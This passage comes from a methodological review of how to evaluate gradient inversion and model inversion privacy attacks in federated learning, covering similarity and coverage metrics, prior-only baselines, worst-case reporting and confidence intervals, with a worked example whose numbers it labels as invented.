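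Attack papers also tend to choose easy conditions. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that researchers have demonstrated gradient inversion under ideal settings and with extra assumptions. *CENSOR* (2025) tested five attacks and found that most succeed only early in training. After the first few passes through the data, only Li, Zhang and colleagues' generator attack still produced high-quality images, which are weak evidence of a leak because that attack can generate a convincing image from little more than the label.

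*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack paper needs only one setting in which the attack works, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many. Whether a setting that favours the attacker is a flaw therefore depends on what the paper claims. *CENSOR* tests its defence on batches of one image, which are easier to attack, so its success is stronger evidence that the defence works. Valadi and colleagues, who argue that attacks mostly fail on modern networks, tuned each attack to maximise SSIM against the original images. Real attackers don't have the originals and couldn't do this, but it makes the failures more convincing. The same tuning would be misleading in a paper that claimed a high success rate.

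### How much of the training set came back?

Wen and colleagues tried to standardize such comparisons with a definition, a set of measures and a benchmark of ten attacks. Under their definition, an attack must return as many pictures as there are private images. Without this limit, an attacker could return every possible image, which would include all the private ones but reveal nothing. The attacker may make more pictures and choose among them, but only by a rule that uses no information about the private images.

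Their definition also requires specifying whether the attacker targets a fixed training set or the data behind one update, whether the attacker can see inside the model or only query it, and what similar data the attacker has.

They match each reconstruction $\hat x$ to the closest private image, $f(\hat x)$, and report two numbers. One is the average distance between the pairs. The other is the coverage, the share of the private set $D$ that is the closest match for at least one reconstruction in the returned set $\hat D$:

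$$\alpha = \frac{|\{f(\hat x) : \hat x \in \hat D\}|}{|D|}.$$

Coverage reveals when an attack keeps returning good copies of the same few images. But it is easy to misread, as these results for a face classifier trained on 20,000 images show. MI-Face searches for pixels that make the classifier confident, Inv-Alignment trains a network to turn the classifier's outputs back into pictures, and PLG-MI uses a GAN.

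| Attack | FID | Average SSIM | Coverage, matching by SSIM | Coverage, matching by PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-Face | 337 | 0.023 | 54.8% | 10.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' gradient attack | 383 | 0.040 | 52.0% | 2.0% |
| Inv-Alignment | 358 | 0.328 | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| PLG-MI | 85 | 0.161 | 18.5% | 13.5% |

The two attacks with the lowest SSIM have the highest coverage by SSIM. Every reconstruction is matched to its closest private image, however poor the match. Noise matches every private image about equally well, so its closest matches are spread across the set.

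Wen and colleagues match reconstructions only to images of the same class, and their classifier appears to distinguish 1,000 people. If each person has 20 photographs, an attack that returns the same picture of each person every time will cover 5% of the set, and one whose pictures match each person's photographs at random will cover about 64%. MI-Face is near 64%, and Inv-Alignment is near 5%. With only 1,000 training images, and so probably one per person, MI-Face reached 100% coverage with an SSIM of 0.014.

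Coverage therefore means little without the distance. An evaluator could make it more informative by counting a match only when the distance is below a stated limit, and by reporting the coverage that unrelated pictures achieve for comparison.

The table is also evidence against an SSIM threshold of 0.3. PLG-MI averages 0.161, so the threshold would classify it as harmless, but it is one of the three attacks whose faces Wen and colleagues judged best by eye. In a separate test on the same type of classifier and face collection, Ho and colleagues' language model usually matched PLG-MI's pictures to the right person.

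In one experiment, Wen and colleagues broke their own rule against using the private images to select reconstructions. They kept the reconstructions with the highest PSNR against their targets, then asked a language model which of six looked most like the original.

Another of their experiments is worth copying. They added a black square to the corner of some training photographs and checked whether it appeared in the reconstructions. DeepInversion, an attack that uses no outside images, reproduced the square clearly, so that detail must have come from the model. An evaluator of gradient inversion could put a random four-digit number on a badge in each private photograph. A generator would produce the right number by chance only once in 10,000 tries, so even a few correct numbers would show that they came from the gradient.

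### The same attacker without the signal

*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attacks that use model explanations, which are outputs that help people understand a prediction, such as a map of the pixels that influenced it. The review excludes gradients shared in federated learning, but it deals with the same problem of separating what a signal reveals from what the attacker could have done without it.

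They recommend running the same attack with and without the explanation and changing nothing else, which is another form of the prior-only baseline. Many of the studies they reviewed changed several things at once. One new method for detecting training images beat older ones partly because it used explanations and partly because it queried the model more cleverly, and a version without explanations also beat many of the older methods. Similarly, if a new diffusion attack beats an old GAN attack, the difference may come from a better generator or a better search.

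For reconstructed images, they recommend reporting a measure of the private information itself, such as re-identification or how accurately a sensitive attribute can be inferred, alongside the similarity scores. They also recommend reporting how much the attack improves on what the attacker could achieve from prior knowledge or predictions alone.

They also ask researchers to state whose data is at risk separately from who uses the system. In federated learning, the client may be a hospital, while the people at risk are its patients and anyone else in the photographs. A test that counts the hospital as one participant would not distinguish exposing one patient from exposing a thousand.

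The recommendations come from inconsistencies the reviewers found between papers. Nobody appears to have tested whether evaluations that follow them lead to better decisions.

### What to include

An evaluation of realistic reconstructions should report the threat model and prior, fidelity, realism, identity match, sensitive attributes, a prior-only baseline, worst cases, the selection rule, and the sample size and the resulting uncertainty.

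The threat model should state whether the server may alter the model, how many images and training steps go into an update, and how far training has progressed. It should also describe the network, because Guo and colleagues found that attacks that adjust a generator's weights rely on the sigmoid, a smooth activation function that most modern image classifiers don't use. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* states its assumption that the attacker knows the labels, so readers can judge whether that suits their own case. The description of the prior should name the generator's training data and say whether it included any of the people or images under attack.

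One pixel score and one feature score are enough to measure fidelity. Evaluators should compute both for the private part of the picture as well as the whole. If they report FID, they should label it as a measure of realism, which matters mainly for the risk of false attribution.

To test identity, an evaluator should compare reconstructions with different photographs of the same people, using a recogniser that the attack didn't use. The report should give the number of candidates and the recogniser's success rate on the original photographs, which is the best result a reconstruction could be expected to achieve. Attributes need a separate test, because a picture can reveal a diagnosis without showing who the patient is. If 80% of people don't wear glasses, always guessing "no glasses" is right 80% of the time, so 82% accuracy from reconstructions is little evidence of a leak.

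Each of these scores needs its own prior-only baseline, with the same label, number of tries and selection rule as the attack.

Averages can hide the people at greatest risk. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence that exposes one training example and protects all the others. Its average result improves as more protected examples are added, but the exposed example is no safer. In a real test, an attacker trying to tell which examples had been in the training set correctly identified 4% of those that had and wrongly flagged 0.1% of those that had not. For the most vulnerable example, the attacker's success rate was 99.9%.

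The best reconstruction in a single test may be luck, so it doesn't identify the most vulnerable person. An evaluator can check by attacking the same photograph again with a gradient from another training step or with fresh noise. If the attack reconstructs the photograph well every time, the person in it is at risk.

Averaging over attacks causes a similar problem, since a real attacker will use the one that works best. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* tested defences against five attacks on CIFAR-10 and reported the average SSIM of the reconstructions. The paper's own defence, NODE, adds noise at right angles to the gradient, while Soteria, an older defence, hides some entries in the last layer.

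| Defence | Mean SSIM over five attacks | SSIM of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.546 | 0.987 |
| Deleting 90% of gradient entries | 0.220 | 0.851 |
| Soteria | 0.250 | 0.412 |
| NODE, strongest setting | 0.062 | 0.156 |

On average, deleting entries protects slightly better than Soteria, but it does much worse against the strongest attack. Soteria's protection also depends on the data. On chest X-rays, the strongest attack scored 0.962 against Soteria and 0.951 with no defence.

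An evaluation should report how the evaluator chose which images to attack and which results to keep. A paper may focus on vulnerable images, such as those with large gradients, if it reports what share of all images they make up and whether an attacker could pick them out.

Finally, the sample size limits what a failed attack can show. If an attack fails on all of $n$ images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about $3/n$ when $n$ is large. After 100 failures and no successes, the true rate could still be 3%. If a figure shows only eight images and the attack fails on all of them, the rate could be about 31%.

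### Two invented attacks

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier sorts faces into four equal groups by sex and age, and two attacks each try to reconstruct one photograph of each of 1,000 people. Attack A uses a face generator and returns sharp pictures, while Attack B uses no generator and returns blurred ones. A recogniser compares every reconstruction with a photograph of each of the 1,000 people other than the one the attacks tried to reconstruct.

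Each attack has a baseline that uses the person's group but not the rest of the gradient. The baseline for A is a random face of the right sex and age from the generator, and the baseline for B is the group's average face.

| Score | A | A's baseline | B | B's baseline | Which attack looks worse for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (decibels) | 11.6 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 14.5 | B |
| SSIM | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.40 | B |
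| LPIPS (lower is closer) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 | A |
| FID (lower is more realistic) | 12 | 11 | 180 | 310 | A |
| Glasses shown correctly | 69% | 68% | 92% | 80% | B |
| Right person ranked first | 0.6% | 0.4% | 22.0% | 0.4% | B |

B is a greater threat than A, even though its pictures look much worse. Using the full gradient improves B's LPIPS by 0.08 over its baseline, but improves A's by only 0.01. A's pictures are sharp because its generator produces sharp faces. Readers of a paper that reported only LPIPS and FID, without the baselines, would wrongly conclude that A was the greater threat, and the sample pictures would seem to confirm this.

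A's baseline identifies four people and A identifies six. To see how much that difference means, the evaluator can calculate a 95% interval for each rate. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate among $n$ people and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval, which works well for small counts, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

This gives 0.3% to 1.3% for A, 0.2% to 1.0% for the baseline and 19.5% to 24.7% for B. Suppose A and its baseline never identified the same person. If the gradient made no difference, each of the ten successes would be equally likely to come from A or the baseline, and A would get at least six of them 38% of the time. A's result is therefore no evidence of a leak.

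This result isn't evidence of safety either, because the 95% interval for the gap between A and its baseline runs from about −0.4 to +0.8 percentage points. The gradient might therefore help A identify up to eight more people in a thousand. The evaluator would need about 19,500 people, in sets of 1,000 candidates, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 0.6% and 0.4%.

The average also understates the risk from B. Suppose that before the test, the evaluator had marked the 50 people with the largest gradients, and B identified 41 of them. The rate for those 50 is 82%, with an interval from 69% to 90%, compared with 19% for everyone else. A server can measure the size of each gradient it receives, so a real attacker could pick out the same people.

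### When the scores disagree

Each common pattern of disagreement has a most likely explanation. A result is "at the baseline" if, allowing for uncertainty, it is no better than the same kind of guess made without the gradient.

| Pattern | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Good LPIPS or FID, but identity match at the baseline | The generator probably supplied the face. Attributes may still have leaked. |
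| Poor LPIPS or FID, but identity match well above the baseline | The person's identity leaked, however bad the picture looks. |
| PSNR or SSIM above the baseline, but identity match at the baseline | The attack recovered the scene or the colours, or the recogniser can't read such pictures. |
| Image scores at the baseline, but identity match above it | The attack probably recovered a likeness in another pose or position. A second recogniser should confirm it. |
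| A classifier trained on the private images accepts the picture, but an independent recogniser rejects it | The picture probably contains patterns that fool the classifier. It shouldn't count as an identity match. |
| The picture matches the private photograph, but not other photographs of the person | Details of that photograph leaked, but perhaps not a usable likeness. |
| The picture matches other photographs of the person, but not the private one in particular | A likeness leaked, but perhaps little else in the photograph. |
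| Average at the baseline, but a few people far above it | If the attack succeeds on the same people again, they are at risk. If it doesn't, the first results were probably luck. |

A recogniser that fails on good pictures can make a serious leak look harmless. Suppose the private photographs are 48 pixels wide and the recogniser identifies the right person in 40% of the originals and 20% of the reconstructions. The attack then achieved half of what was possible in this test, and someone who knew the subjects might recognise many more of the reconstructions. If the recogniser fails on nearly all the originals, the test is useless and the evaluator needs another way to check whether people can be identified.

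When every score is at its baseline, the attack learned nothing that the test could measure, though another attack might still succeed.
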